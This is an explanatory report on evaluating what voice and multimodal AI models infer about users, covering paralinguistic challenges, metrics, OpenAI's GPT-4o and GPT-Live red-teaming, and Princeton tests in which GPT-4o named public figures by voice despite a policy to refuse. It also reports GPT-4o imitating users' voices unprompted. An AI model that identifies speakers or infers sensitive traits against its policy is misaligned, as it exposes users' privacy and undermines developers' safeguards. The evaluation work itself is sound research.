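# Evaluating What Speech and Multimodal Models Can Infer About Their Users Without Being Asked

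## What a voice or photograph gives away, and how inference from it is measured

Speech and multimodal models, such as ChatGPT's voice mode and Google's Gemini, are AI systems that take in sound or images as well as text. People who talk to such a system, or show it a picture, send it more than their request. When a user says "I'm fine", the recording includes pitch, loudness, pace and voice quality that a transcript leaves out, and these give some evidence of the speaker's age, sex, accent and mood. A blocked nose, a second person in the room or a station announcement may also be audible. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) note in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, a test of voice systems from the company Hume AI, that "I'm fine" can work as reassurance, irritation, resignation, sarcasm or distress, depending on the delivery.

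An incidental signal is information about a person that comes with the input but is not part of the request. In speech, many of these signals are paralinguistic cues, meaning everything except the words, such as pitch, pace, pauses, voice quality, coughs and sighs. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark mainly for speech generation, distinguishes more than 100 such features. Some cues point to lasting speaker traits, such as age, accent and identity, and others to temporary speaker states, such as mood, fatigue or a cold. Photographs also contain incidental signals. For example, a photo sent to ask why a houseplant is wilting may also show the view through the window behind it.

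Evaluators therefore have to establish what a model can infer from such signals, and also find abilities that nobody requested or listed and that may have no test.

### From waveform to vectors

A microphone records air pressure as a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second for speech, so a three-second clip has 48,000 numbers. Many systems then compute a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge Revisited* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and colleagues, 2024) used 64 bands and 32-millisecond windows of sound, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds, so one second of speech becomes about a hundred columns of 64 numbers. Other systems start from the raw waveform instead.

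The sound then goes to the encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of audio. The encoder converts it into a sequence of vectors, long lists of numbers that each describe a short stretch of sound in its context. *ParaLBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) writes this step as h = f(x), where x is the sound, f is the encoder and h is a table with one row per stretch. The rows rarely have the length that the next network expects, so a projector converts them to that length. In the simplest case, the projector is a single learned matrix W, and its output is hW.

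In *ParaLBench* the converted rows go to a small classifier, whereas in an audio language model they go to the language model. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture as an encoder, a projector and a language model. A language model handles text as vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. The vectors from the sound are placed in the same sequence as those from the written instructions, and the model computes its answer from all of them.

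No step in this chain is designed to remove tone of voice, but how much of it survives depends on the encoder and its output format. Some designs replace the continuous vectors with discrete tokens from a fixed list. Luo and colleagues warn that this compression can discard acoustic cues. They add that continuous vectors preserve more of these cues but also give an attacker more opportunity to manipulate the model.

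In a cascaded system, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and the language model receives only the text. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Princeton, gives the early versions of Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's voice mode as examples. The transcript omits intonation, emphasis, pauses, laughter and background sound, and often doesn't show that two people were speaking. Its vocabulary and subject matter can still reveal a good deal about a speaker's age, region or health.

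Wang, Sailor and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs*, measured the difference. They asked several systems direct questions about the emotion, gender and number of speakers in real-life recordings, had another language model grade the answers, and converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. Two cascaded systems scored between 33 and 46, and three audio language models scored between 52 and 68. The cascaded systems scored well above zero because the speakers' words provide some clues and a guess about gender is right about half the time. A fourth audio model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored only about 30, for a reason explained below that has little to do with hearing.

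Images go through a similar process. An encoder cuts the picture into patches and converts each into a vector, and a projector passes the vectors to the language model. Usually, no step comparable to transcription removes the background and keeps only the subject of the photo, such as a plant.

### Computational paralinguistics

Researchers were classifying speakers by voice long before language models could process audio. Their field, computational paralinguistics, covers the automatic detection and analysis of non-verbal information in speech, such as emotion, health, age and gender. Researchers have commonly compared their methods through a yearly series of challenges that began in 2009 at Interspeech, a speech research conference. The organisers release labelled recordings, withhold the labels for a test set, and score teams' predictions.

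The first emotion challenge, described in *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009), used about nine hours of German speech from 51 children giving commands to Sony's pet robot Aibo. The children believed the robot was responding to them, but a human operator steered it through a fixed sequence of actions and made it disobey now and then, so the irritation in the recordings was not acted. Five labellers marked the emotion word by word. The organisers also supplied 384 hand-designed acoustic features per clip. They took 16 measurements at each moment, including pitch, energy and the ratio of harmonic sound to noise, added the rate of change of each, and summarised the resulting 32 curves with 12 statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the slope. A standard classifier then learned which values went with which label.

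Age and gender followed in 2010. In the next round, teams had to tell drunk speakers from sober ones and sleepy speakers from alert ones (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2011, *The INTERSPEECH 2011 Speaker State Challenge*). The organizers' baseline systems scored 65.9% and 70.3%, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. *The INTERSPEECH 2017 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2017) added colds, with recordings of 630 people and a baseline of 71.0% on the same measure. By then the standard set had grown to 6,373 features. Judging by the titles in the bibliography of *An Introduction to Silent Paralinguistics* (2025), other rounds dealt with autism, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and the coughs of people with COVID-19.

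These figures are modest, but they show that a few seconds of speech contain measurable traces of alcohol, tiredness and infection, and that a simple classifier from before the era of language models can detect some of them.

Hand-made features gradually gave way to representations that a network learns by itself. In the 2017 cold task, a network that learned directly from the waveform reached 60.0%, against 70.2% for the hand-made features. Learned representations later pulled ahead through pretraining on far larger collections of speech, in models such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and OpenAI's Whisper. The first two learn largely without human labels, for instance by predicting hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them. Their builders presented and tested these models as tools for speech recognition, but a growing number of studies found that they also pick up mood, age and health.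 This led Zhang and colleagues to run 14 such models on 13 paralinguistic tasks. *ParaCalib* (2026) describes the same move to pretrained encoders in the detection of depression, where labelled recordings are scarce. Part of these models' strength is that they capture "both acoustic and linguistic properties of speech", as *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) puts it.

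That mixture complicates any claim of progress. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tried 43 newer models on the 2009 test and tuned the best five. The top scores were 71.7% with two emotion classes and 45.4% with five, compared with 70.3% and 41.7% for the 2009 winners. Newer models did not generally do better than older ones, and the researchers had chosen the best settings on the test data itself, which inflates the new models' scores. They suspect that Whisper, which scored highest on five classes, did well partly because its training included German. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, added a large collection of English podcasts and again found a plateau. They also describe an earlier case in which pretrained models became much better at judging whether an emotion was pleasant or unpleasant,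 and later analysis traced the gain to the words rather than to any new feature of the voice.

Emotion is a hard case because even human labellers disagree about it, and neither study tested a general audio language model. Still, the results suggest that the large change in these years was in the range of traits a single model can help detect. In 2011, a team built one classifier for drunkenness and another for sleepiness. A pretrained encoder produces features that help detect both, along with traits that nobody had in mind when training it.

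### Measures

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it means little unless we know how often guessing would be right. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two equally common classes and about 8% of the time with twelve candidate speakers, so 40% accuracy would be a strong result in the second case. Sample size also matters. Someone who tosses a coin for each clip has about a one in four chance of getting at least 60% right on 20 clips, but this practically never happens on 2,000.

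Unequal class sizes cause a different problem. In the training data of the 2017 cold task, 970 clips came from people with a cold and 8,535 from people without one, so a model that never reported a cold would have an accuracy of 89.8%. The usual remedy is to calculate recall, the share of a class's members that the model identifies, for each class and average the results. This model's recall would be 0% for clips with a cold and 100% for clips without one, so its average would be 50%, the same as guessing would give. The challenges have used this measure, called unweighted average recall, since 2009.

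Macro-F1 also accounts for false alarms. Each class has a precision P (for "ill", the share of the model's "ill" answers that are correct) and a recall R. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. Suppose a second model finds 6 of the 10 ill speakers and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 healthy ones. For "ill", precision is 6/15 and recall is 6/10, so F1 is 0.48. For "healthy", F1 is 0.93.

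| Model | Accuracy | Recall averaged over classes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "healthy" | 90% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Finds 6 of 10 ill, flags 9 of 90 healthy | 87% | 75% | 0.70 |

The useful model has the lower accuracy.

Equal error rate is a measure of speaker verification, in which a system scores the similarity of two recordings and accepts them as the same person if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system reject more genuine pairs and accept fewer pairs of strangers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine pairs rejected equals the share of stranger pairs accepted. If some threshold rejects 8 of 100 genuine pairs and accepts 80 of 1,000 pairs of strangers, the rate is 8%. Guessing gives 50%. An 8% rate can still be too high to be useful, because a search for one voice among 1,000 strangers at that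 threshold would return about 80 wrong people.

Many general models decline some questions, so evaluations also need to report the refusal rate, the share of test questions that a model refuses to answer. A model that answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 30 right has a refusal rate of 60%, and its accuracy is 75% on the questions it answered but 30% overall.

### Three controls

A model can score well without inferring anything from the voice, because the words may give the answer away. In a transcript-only control, the model gets the same question with only the text of the speech, and whatever it can still answer did not depend on the sound. Before testing whether GPT-4o recognises well-known people by voice, He et al. used this control to remove every clip whose speaker the model could name from the transcript alone. The organisers of the 2011 challenge used a simpler version, deleting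 188 recordings from the sleepiness test because the speakers gave verbal hints such as "I'm very tired".

A matched pair holds everything constant except the cue under test, so any change in the output comes from that cue. For example, an actor might speak the same sentence first calmly and then in tears. He and colleagues had 43 synthetic voices speak an identical sentence and compared the model's decisions. With real people the match is never perfect, though the 2011 drunkenness recordings come close. Each volunteer spoke once after drinking and again, at least two weeks later, sober, in the same surroundings and with the same member of staff. But the sober session always came second, so practice could also explain differences between the recordings.

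Practice is a confound here, a difference between the groups other than the trait being tested that lets a classifier score well. Health data contain many confounds. For example, if patients speak into a hospital microphone and healthy volunteers speak into their own phones, a classifier can separate the groups by the microphone.

The most basic safeguard is the speaker-disjoint split, in which no person appears in both the training and the test data. Without it, a classifier can learn that a particular voice belongs to a patient and then recognise that voice in the test data. Schuller and colleagues complained in 2009 that most emotion research still ignored this problem. They took their training data from one school and their test data from another, so the room acoustics differed too. Splitting by speaker also shows how small some datasets are. The 970 clips of people with a cold in the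 2017 data came from 37 speakers. The split doesn't prevent a classifier from identifying patients by the hospital microphone, because the patients in the test data were recorded with it too.

### Four questions

"Can the model tell that I am ill?" runs together four questions that need different tests.

The paralinguistics challenges test whether speech contains information about particular traits by training a dedicated classifier and testing it on new speakers. Success shows that the information is there, as long as the controls hold, but failure is weaker evidence of its absence because a better classifier might succeed. There is no good reason to expect a voice to reveal some attributes, such as intelligence, and OpenAI's safety documents treat such guesses separately from inferences that the audio can support, such as accent.

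Information about the speaker may be present in the recording but be lost in the encoder or in the compression into tokens. Testing whether the model encodes it requires access to the model's internal vectors.

To test whether a model can report what it infers, an evaluator asks it directly. Most benchmarks do this zero-shot, without giving examples in the prompt or training the model for the test. A wrong answer or a refusal can hide an ability, and probably did in the test by Wang and colleagues, where GPT-4o scored about 30. They ran the model through Microsoft's cloud service, which filters content, and found that it would not answer questions about speaker characteristics. On questions that mixed content with emotion or gender, the same model scored 67 and 69, the best results of the six systems. These scores do not prove that GPT-4o used the tone, because one of the cascaded systems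 scored 56 and 64 on the same questions with the transcript alone. But they do show that the low score on direct questions reflects the filter at least as much as the model.

Evaluations can test whether a model uses or discloses what it infers about a user without being asked. Disclosure is visible in ordinary conversations if someone reads enough of them. For example, an assistant might remark on a user's cough while setting a timer. Use can be invisible in those conversations, because a model may give different advice to an old and a young voice without ever mentioning age. Only a matched pair will reveal that difference. However, Ayllon and colleagues found that some voice agents respond mainly to the words even though they receive the sound.

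If a model reports a trait correctly when the words are controlled for, the trait must be in the signal and the model must encode it. A failure to report the trait doesn't show whether the model encodes it. A model can also report a trait without using it, or use it without reporting it. A fluent answer is not evidence by itself, because a model can state a stereotype with complete confidence about a trait that left no trace in the recording.

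### What "unrequested" can mean

An inference can be unrequested because the user did not ask for it, as with the remark about the cough. It can also be one the developer did not intend, even if the user asked for it, as when a user wants the model to name the person speaking in a recording and the developer meant it to refuse. Or it can be an ability that no part of the training aimed at. Pretrained speech encoders fit this last description fairly well, since their builders wanted speech recognition and got information about mood and age as well. The claim is much harder to support for commercial models, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data, and a large collection of online video surely includes people who say they have a cold.

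The survey by Luo and colleagues defines privacy risk as the chance that an audio language model will infer, retain or disclose information "beyond what is necessary for the requested task", and sorts the risks into four groups.

- Identity leakage is the exposure or reconstruction of information specific to one speaker, such as a voiceprint, the set of vocal characteristics by which a system can recognise a person.
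- Sensitive attribute inference covers demographic, emotional, health-related, socioeconomic or geographic attributes that the request did not mention.
- Contextual and bystander leakage concerns background speakers, nearby conversations and places. The survey cites work in which models inferred a location from ambient sound, and other work in which they failed to keep a user's voice apart from private talk in the background.
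- Interactional leakage happens over time, when a system carries sensitive information from one turn, session or user of a shared device to another.

The categories are based on what information leaks and whom it belongs to. They don't address how the ability arose, and they combine inference and disclosure, although a model can do either without the other. Luo and colleagues also report that researchers working on defenses have concentrated on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and given little attention to privacy.

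### Three ways of looking

A latent ability is one that a model has under some condition but does not show in ordinary use or standard tests. Evaluators have three main ways to look for one.

Probing means training a small classifier, the probe, on a model's internal states to test whether they contain some piece of information. A probe can detect the information even when the model refuses to answer, but this does not show whether the model ever uses it.

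Elicitation is the attempt to get the best performance a model can reach, using better prompts, examples, added tools or further training (fine-tuning). The evaluator has to know beforehand which ability to elicit, and a poor result may only mean that the elicitation was not good enough.

Red-teaming is open-ended testing in which people or programs look for harmful or unexpected behaviour. It does not need a list of abilities to test, so it can find one that nobody had thought of, but the results depend heavily on who is looking and for how long.

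## Red-teaming before release: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company tested a voice model before release. A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. GPT-4o handles text, sound and images in a single neural network, so it receives the tone of voice and background noise that a cascaded system loses in transcription. OpenAI first listed the risks it expected from a speech model, then had outside experts look for others, turned their discoveries into scored tests, and built safeguards.

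### Four phases of outside testing

Between early March and late June 2024, OpenAI gave successive versions of GPT-4o to more than 100 outside testers. Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Inputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Sound, text | One exchange |
| 2 | 30 | With early safeguards | Sound, images, text | One exchange or several |
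| 3 | 65 | With improved safeguards | Sound, images, text | Several exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the iPhone app | Sound, video | Several exchanges, in real time |

Latent abilities are much easier to find before the developer trains a model to refuse, because a model with few safeguards will usually try to answer a question about a speaker, and the tester can then check whether the answer is right. In 2024, the version with the fewest safeguards went to the smallest group of testers, who could hold only single-turn exchanges with it. Most testers worked on versions that already had some refusal training.

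OpenAI asked the testers to explore the model's capabilities, assess new risks and try to break the safeguards. The testers reported expertise in fields including linguistics, biometrics, healthcare, law and child safety. The subjects they tested included identifying people, working out locations, perceiving emotions and attributing traits to speakers. Illness, age and intoxication are not among the subjects named. A tester could have tried them under the heading of sensitive traits, but only if someone thought to do so.

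In rare cases, GPT-4o replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. Imitating a voice requires detailed information about it, so this is evidence that GPT-4o encodes more about a speaker than the words. It doesn't show that the model could state the speaker's age or notice a cold. In response, OpenAI added a separate classifier that compares the outgoing voice with the approved one and cuts the reply off if they differ. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4% of its alarms in English were false, and about 5% in other languages.

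Anyone listening can hear imitation. If the model had instead given shorter explanations to users who sounded old, a tester would probably not have noticed.

### From discoveries to scores

OpenAI built quantitative evaluations from the testers' conversations. A program or a person graded each reply against a criterion, such as whether the model had refused. OpenAI sometimes generated more examples based on what the testers had found, and sometimes reused their material with other voices to check whether a safeguard still worked.

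This procedure lets OpenAI count how often a behaviour occurs after a tester has seen it once, and compare an early model with a later one. However, OpenAI has no reason to build a test for a behaviour that nobody reported, so the tests miss what the testers missed. Some subjects that the testers did cover also have no score. OpenAI's chapter on observed safety challenges gives figures for speaker identification and questions about traits, but none for perceiving emotions or working out locations.

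### Ungrounded inference and sensitive traits

OpenAI defined two categories of questions about a speaker's characteristics and trained GPT-4o to treat them differently. Ungrounded inference covers characteristics that "could not be determined solely from audio content". OpenAI's examples are race, occupation, socioeconomic status, religious beliefs, personality, politics, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. GPT-4o should refuse these questions. Sensitive trait attribution covers characteristics that "could plausibly be determined solely from audio content", with accent and nationality as the examples. GPT-4o should answer these questions but hedge, for example by saying that the speaker sounds as if they have a British accent.

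The terms were not widely used. Willison (2024) listed both as new to him in *8th August 2024*, a post on his blog about software and AI.

Neither set of examples includes intoxication, age or depression, so we have to categorize them using the definitions. Intoxication seems to belong with accent. In the 2011 speaker-state challenge, even a simple classifier distinguished drunk from sober speech better than chance. "Plausibly" is a weak requirement, and this result probably meets it. However, the classifier was wrong about a third of the time when drunk and sober speech were weighted equally. Even a hedged remark that someone sounds drunk could do a lot of harm if an employer is asking.

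Age can fall into either category, depending on how precisely the user asks. Most people can tell a child from an adult over the telephone, and "they sound middle-aged" is much like the answer about a British accent. But nobody can tell from a voice that a speaker is exactly 43, so an exact age belongs in the other category.

Depression is the hardest of these to classify. Researchers build detectors for it from speech, but a difference between groups of patients and healthy volunteers may be too small to support a judgement about one person. Under the definition, the model should refuse to guess at depression while the evidence is weak, because the guess would be ungrounded, but answer with a hedge if the evidence improves. This seems backwards, because an accurate guess about someone's mental health invades their privacy more than a random one does.

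The difficulty is that the two categories guard against different harms. With ungrounded inference, OpenAI worries about bias and inaccuracy. A baseless guess may deprive people of opportunities or repeat a stereotype. With sensitive traits, it worries about surveillance and about worse service for people with some kinds of voice. Surveillance works better when the inference is correct. A hedge helps with bias and inaccuracy by warning the listener that the model may be wrong, but someone who wants to sort callers by nationality can ignore it.

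There are good reasons to ask whether the sound supports an inference at all. A recording gives no sensible basis for guessing someone's intelligence, so the user loses nothing when the model refuses. Actors and language learners, for example, have ordinary reasons to ask about accents, and a blanket refusal would leave them without an answer. The definition also gives graders a clearer test than "sensitive", a word they would often disagree about.

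Whether an inference is grounded does not by itself settle whether a model should disclose it. Taken literally, the rule has GPT-4o refuse to guess a speaker's eye colour, which is harmless, but might let it give a hedged answer about the speaker's drinking. The examples are also closer than they look, because accent varies with class and ethnicity in many countries. A model that names an accent gives the user much of the basis for guessing either. Before applying these categories to health, a developer would need a second test of how much harm a correct answer could do. The two definitions do not include such a test, though OpenAI may have other rules that cover medical guesses.

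### What the scores measure

The deployed model did better than the early one on all three measures. Each score is the proportion of replies that followed the policy.

| Behaviour | Early GPT-4o | Deployed GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identifies a speaker when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Handles questions about traits correctly | 0.60 | 0.84 |

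OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify a speaker from the voice alone, even a celebrity's, but to answer when the words identified someone. In its example, an unknown person is recorded saying "four score and seven years ago", and the right answer is Abraham Lincoln. The identification tests score refusals and answers separately because a model that refused everything would get full marks for refusing. After training, GPT-4o still failed to answer about one in six of the questions it should have answered.

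Neither score shows whether GPT-4o can recognise a voice. A model that knew thousands of public figures by voice but always declined to name them would score 1.00 on the first measure, and so would a model that always declined but could not tell any two speakers apart. The second measure would not distinguish these models either, because the transcript is enough to recognise a famous quotation. In principle, even a cascaded system could get full marks on both measures. The early model's 0.83 is a little more informative, since it means that about one reply in six broke the policy, but OpenAI does not report how many of those replies named the right person.

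The score for traits combines two kinds of question. A model can lose marks by guessing at someone's intelligence or by refusing to describe an accent, but only the guess is a privacy failure. Because one figure covers both, we can't tell how much of the remaining 16% came from each. The score is for safe behaviour, and OpenAI does not say that a model had to name the right accent.

All three measures concern requests. They would not register an assistant that mentioned a user's accent while answering a question about train times.

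In the same system card, OpenAI used a different method to measure how much GPT-4o could help someone create a biological threat. It trained a research version to answer dangerous questions directly, so that refusals would not hide what the model knew. Some participants used this version, while others had the ordinary model or only the internet. An equivalent test for voices would take a version without refusal training, play it recordings with known speakers and traits, and count its correct answers. OpenAI reported no such count. At the time, its framework for severe risks covered cybersecurity, biological and similar threats, persuasion and model autonomy, but not inference about users.

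### The trouble with synthetic speech

OpenAI created many of the inputs by having its speech generator, Voice Engine, read aloud large sets of written test questions it already had. It then scored the text of GPT-4o's replies, except in tests where the sound itself mattered, such as those for voice imitation.

Testing with synthetic speech works well when the risk lies in the words. A request for instructions on committing a crime means the same thing in print and in speech, and OpenAI found that GPT-4o's refusals carried over to audio. The model avoided unsafe content in 95% of cases with text and 93% with audio. Synthetic speech is less suited to testing what a model infers from incidental signals. When a synthetic voice reads "I'm fine", the generator determines the delivery, and the recording has no blocked nose, catch in the throat or second person in the room unless someone adds them.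 OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem, saying that its synthetic inputs might not capture intonation, emotional tone, background noise or overlapping speech.

Evaluators also cannot verify a health inference made from a synthetic voice. The voice may sound ill, but no ill person is behind it, so they can only compare the model's answer with the impression the voice was meant to give. OpenAI does not say what share of the inputs for the identification and trait scores was synthetic. The testers spoke to the model themselves, at least in the app, so their conversations are better suited to checking such inferences than the converted datasets.

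Scoring only the text of a reply can also miss a model's use of the incidental signal. A voice model could respond to a tearful user by speaking more slowly and gently without changing a word, and a transcript would not show this.

An advantage of synthetic speech is that the evaluator can change the voice while keeping the words the same. To test fairness, OpenAI gave GPT-4o the same tasks in three of its standard voices and in 27 English voices based on speakers of both sexes from many countries. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, the model did slightly but not significantly worse with the varied voices. On an internal set of conversations, its pattern of refusals and compliance did not differ by voice overall.

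These matched or nearly matched pairs are the closest the system card comes to testing whether the model uses the information it receives about a speaker. The result is reassuring, within limits. OpenAI had trained the model on varied voices to make it behave the same way for all of them. The test voices differed in accent and sex, but OpenAI does not report variation in mood or health. The tests measured correct answers and refusals, so a model that gave men and women different career advice could have passed. Princeton researchers (He et al.) later ran similar tests on GPT-4o from outside the company.

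OpenAI reports anecdotal evidence that GPT-4o's safety behaviour became less reliable with poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions. If this also applies to speaker identification, the 0.98 score could overstate how reliable the safeguard is on a call from a busy street. OpenAI gives no separate score for noisy recordings.

### GPT-Live, two years later

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (8 July 2026) covers the two models the company chose to replace ChatGPT's earlier voice mode, GPT-Live-1 for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini for free ones. Both can listen and speak at the same time. They use pauses, interruptions and changes of pace to decide when to talk, so OpenAI now wants its models to use at least some paralinguistic cues. OpenAI says more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week, according to *one model talks another one thinks*,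 an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The red-teaming started from a better position than in 2024. Internal and external testers first worked with a model that had no safety training and none of the outside filters that monitor conversations in the product. This is the right version for examining what a model can infer, because it has not been trained to decline questions about a speaker, so its mistakes and successes are both visible. Two more rounds followed as OpenAI added safeguards. The subjects tested included speaker identification, sensitive traits, impersonation, self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and "child-coded voice".

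OpenAI says little about what the testers found. Early results led it to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It says the model complied with its policies from the start in some other areas, such as voice cloning and impersonation. It does not place speaker identification or sensitive traits in either group. The published account is consistent with an untrained model that could not recognise speakers, and also with one that could and was willing to name them.

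"Child-coded voice" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to a user who sounds like a child or to a model that does. If it means the user, the safeguard depends on an inference about age that the user never requested. The developer would then want the model to infer the user's age and act on it, perhaps by refusing sexual content, without announcing it. A policy like the one for GPT-4o, which covers only what a model may say in answer to a question, doesn't address this case.

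The score tables have no row for speaker identification, sensitive traits or child-coded voices. One table covers six kinds of conversation: sexual content, illicit behaviour, mental health, personal data, emotional reliance and self-harm. A second, based on synthetic prompts, adds hate and gore. The closest category is personal data, where GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 on the first set, the same as its predecessor, and 0.97 on the second, up from 0.90. OpenAI does not define this category, which could consist of requests unrelated to the voice, such as asking for somebody's home address.

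Two features of the method would limit what these tables could show even if they included speaker traits. The first set of prompts comes from real users who agreed to share their recordings, which should be a clear improvement on synthetic speech. But OpenAI strips personal information from the recordings and de-identifies them. It says it then transcribes the audio, generates a response and grades that response, which leaves unclear whether the model receives the recording or only the transcript, which would lack the paralinguistic cues.

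The second set does go to the model as sound, but OpenAI generates the text from its safety policies and converts it to speech, so the objections to synthetic voices apply again. IT Brief UK's report on the launch lists psychosis and mania among the conditions that OpenAI's new tests addressed. Clinicians recognise mania partly by rapid speech that is hard to interrupt. A generated voice reading a script at an even pace would lack these signs, so it would test only whether the model responds to the words.

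OpenAI points out that the scores do not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. It built the first set around cases the older voice models were handling badly, and aimed the second at areas where it expected problems. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it also makes the older models look worse in comparison than they would on a random sample of conversations.

The 2026 document contains fewer figures on inference from voice than the 2024 one, although the testing behind it began with a more revealing model. It omits the number of testers and languages, and has no figures comparable to the 0.98 and 0.84 for GPT-4o. It is also not OpenAI's latest document on these models, since the company's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for GPT-Live-1.1.

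### What outsiders can repeat

Red-teaming worked well for OpenAI as a way to find problems to fix. In 2024 the company used testers' conversations to build scored tests, which let it measure how much training had changed the model's behaviour. Red-teaming is much weaker as evidence of what a voice model can infer, because it covers only what testers think to look for and what is odd enough to be noticed by chance, such as the model answering in the user's own voice.

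Other researchers also cannot repeat the search. They would need the early versions of the model and the testers' prompts, and preferably a record of failed attempts. Neither system card provides these. Readers learn that people examined sensitive traits in GPT-Live, but not whether they spent an afternoon asking about accents or several weeks testing recordings of ill and healthy speakers.

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers through an API, an interface that lets other people's programs use the model (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Outside researchers can now send the released model hundreds of matched recordings and compare the replies to see whether it treats speakers differently or names them on request. If it refuses to name a speaker, however, they cannot give the same recording to the version without safety training, whose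 answer might show whether the model could recognise the speaker.

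## Identity, promotion and emotion: the Princeton tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o don't show whether the model can recognise a voice at all, or whether a voice affects its decisions when nobody asks about the speaker. A 2025 Princeton study by He and colleagues tested both, along with the model's willingness to judge emotion despite instructions not to. How often GPT-4o refused depended on how the researchers framed the request.

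### Naming public figures

He and colleagues collected YouTube videos of 12 public figures. All the videos came out after June 2024, later than GPT-4o's training data, so the model could not have learned these recordings. For each person, the researchers cut 150 random clips of 5, 10 or 15 seconds from one to two hours of audio. Their transcript-only control, which removed clips whose words alone identified the speaker, excluded 119 of Donald Trump's clips but only five of the comedian Nikki Glaser's.

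GPT-4o then heard the remaining clips and had to produce a name without a list of candidates.

| Speaker | Clips left | Refused | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 31 | 16.1% | 100.0% |
| Kamala Harris | 131 | 6.9% | 72.1% |
| Grant Sanderson | 94 | 7.4% | 70.1% |
| Barack Obama | 92 | 2.2% | 64.4% |
| Vandana Shiva | 131 | 1.5% | 52.7% |
| Samuel Jackson | 123 | 2.4% | 49.2% |
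| Andrew Ng | 130 | 3.1% | 43.7% |
| Billie Eilish | 105 | 10.5% | 42.6% |
| Nikki Glaser | 145 | 6.9% | 40.7% |
| Fei-Fei Li | 130 | 3.1% | 35.7% |
| Jimmy Donaldson | 95 | 2.3% | 31.8% |
| Ocean Vuong | 139 | 6.5% | 11.5% |

OpenAI had scored the deployed model at 0.98 for refusing to identify speakers, but in these tests it refused at most one clip in six. Random guessing would almost never produce the right name, so these results are good evidence that GPT-4o associates some voices with names.

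The individual percentages are less reliable. Trump's 100% comes from 26 answered clips, and accuracy on his clips doesn't show how often the model misidentified other speakers as him. The transcript filter also leaves in clips whose words narrow down who is speaking but don't identify the speaker on their own. Ten seconds of speech about machine learning might not be enough to identify Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, but could be when combined with a rough impression of his voice. Applause or studio acoustics could help in the same way. The clips can also overlap, so 130 clips from one person amount to fewer than 130 independent tests.

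We can infer little about private people from this experiment. He and colleagues think GPT-4o probably learned these voices from recordings that came with the speaker's name, and most people have few such recordings online. Fame doesn't reliably predict recognition either. GPT-4o recognised Jimmy Donaldson, known on YouTube as MrBeast, less than half as often as Grant Sanderson, who explains mathematics there to a far smaller audience. He and colleagues worry that a model might passively identify people who use it a lot. To do that, it would need a different ability, matching a new recording to an earlier one of the same unfamiliar person.

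### Newer models and unfamiliar voices

In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) played general-purpose models two clips from YouTube interviews, asked whether the speaker was the same, and had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o had an equal error rate of 22.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 45.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a dedicated speaker-recognition system had 0.9%.

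Some of GPT-4o's success probably came from detecting when one speaker was a man and the other a woman. It identified the speaker's gender correctly about 97% of the time, and its error rate rose to 38.9% on a harder list without mixed-gender pairs. The test may still understate what the models encode, because none used more than 16 different confidence values, which can hide finer distinctions.

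Open models have the same weakness, but training reduces it. In *TS-SP* (2026), the best of three audio language models had an error rate of 32% before any training for the task, and a fairly simple training method reduced it to 7%. A more elaborate method improved results further on the same kind of recordings, but not on a second dataset. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a harder task, in which the model must also reject fake speech. Results were near random at first and clearly better after fine-tuning. Thebaud and colleagues fed the output of a dedicated recogniser into a small language model and, after some further training on a single graphics processor, reached an error rate of 1.9%. A general model's weakness at recognising strangers' voices is therefore not much of a safeguard, since a developer can add the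 ability with modest computing resources.

Newer models still seem to recognize well-known people. *Omni-DeepSearch* (2026), a benchmark of web searches that start from a sound, includes a test of naming the person or thing in the clip. Gemini 3 Pro was right for 75% of speech clips and the open model MiMo-V2.5 for 29%. This is weaker evidence than the Princeton test because, judging by the percentages, there were probably only 24 speech clips, and the benchmark's filters do not remove clips whose words reveal the answer. None of these studies tested GPT-Live, so they don't show how well OpenAI's newer voice models compare voices.

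### The promotion test

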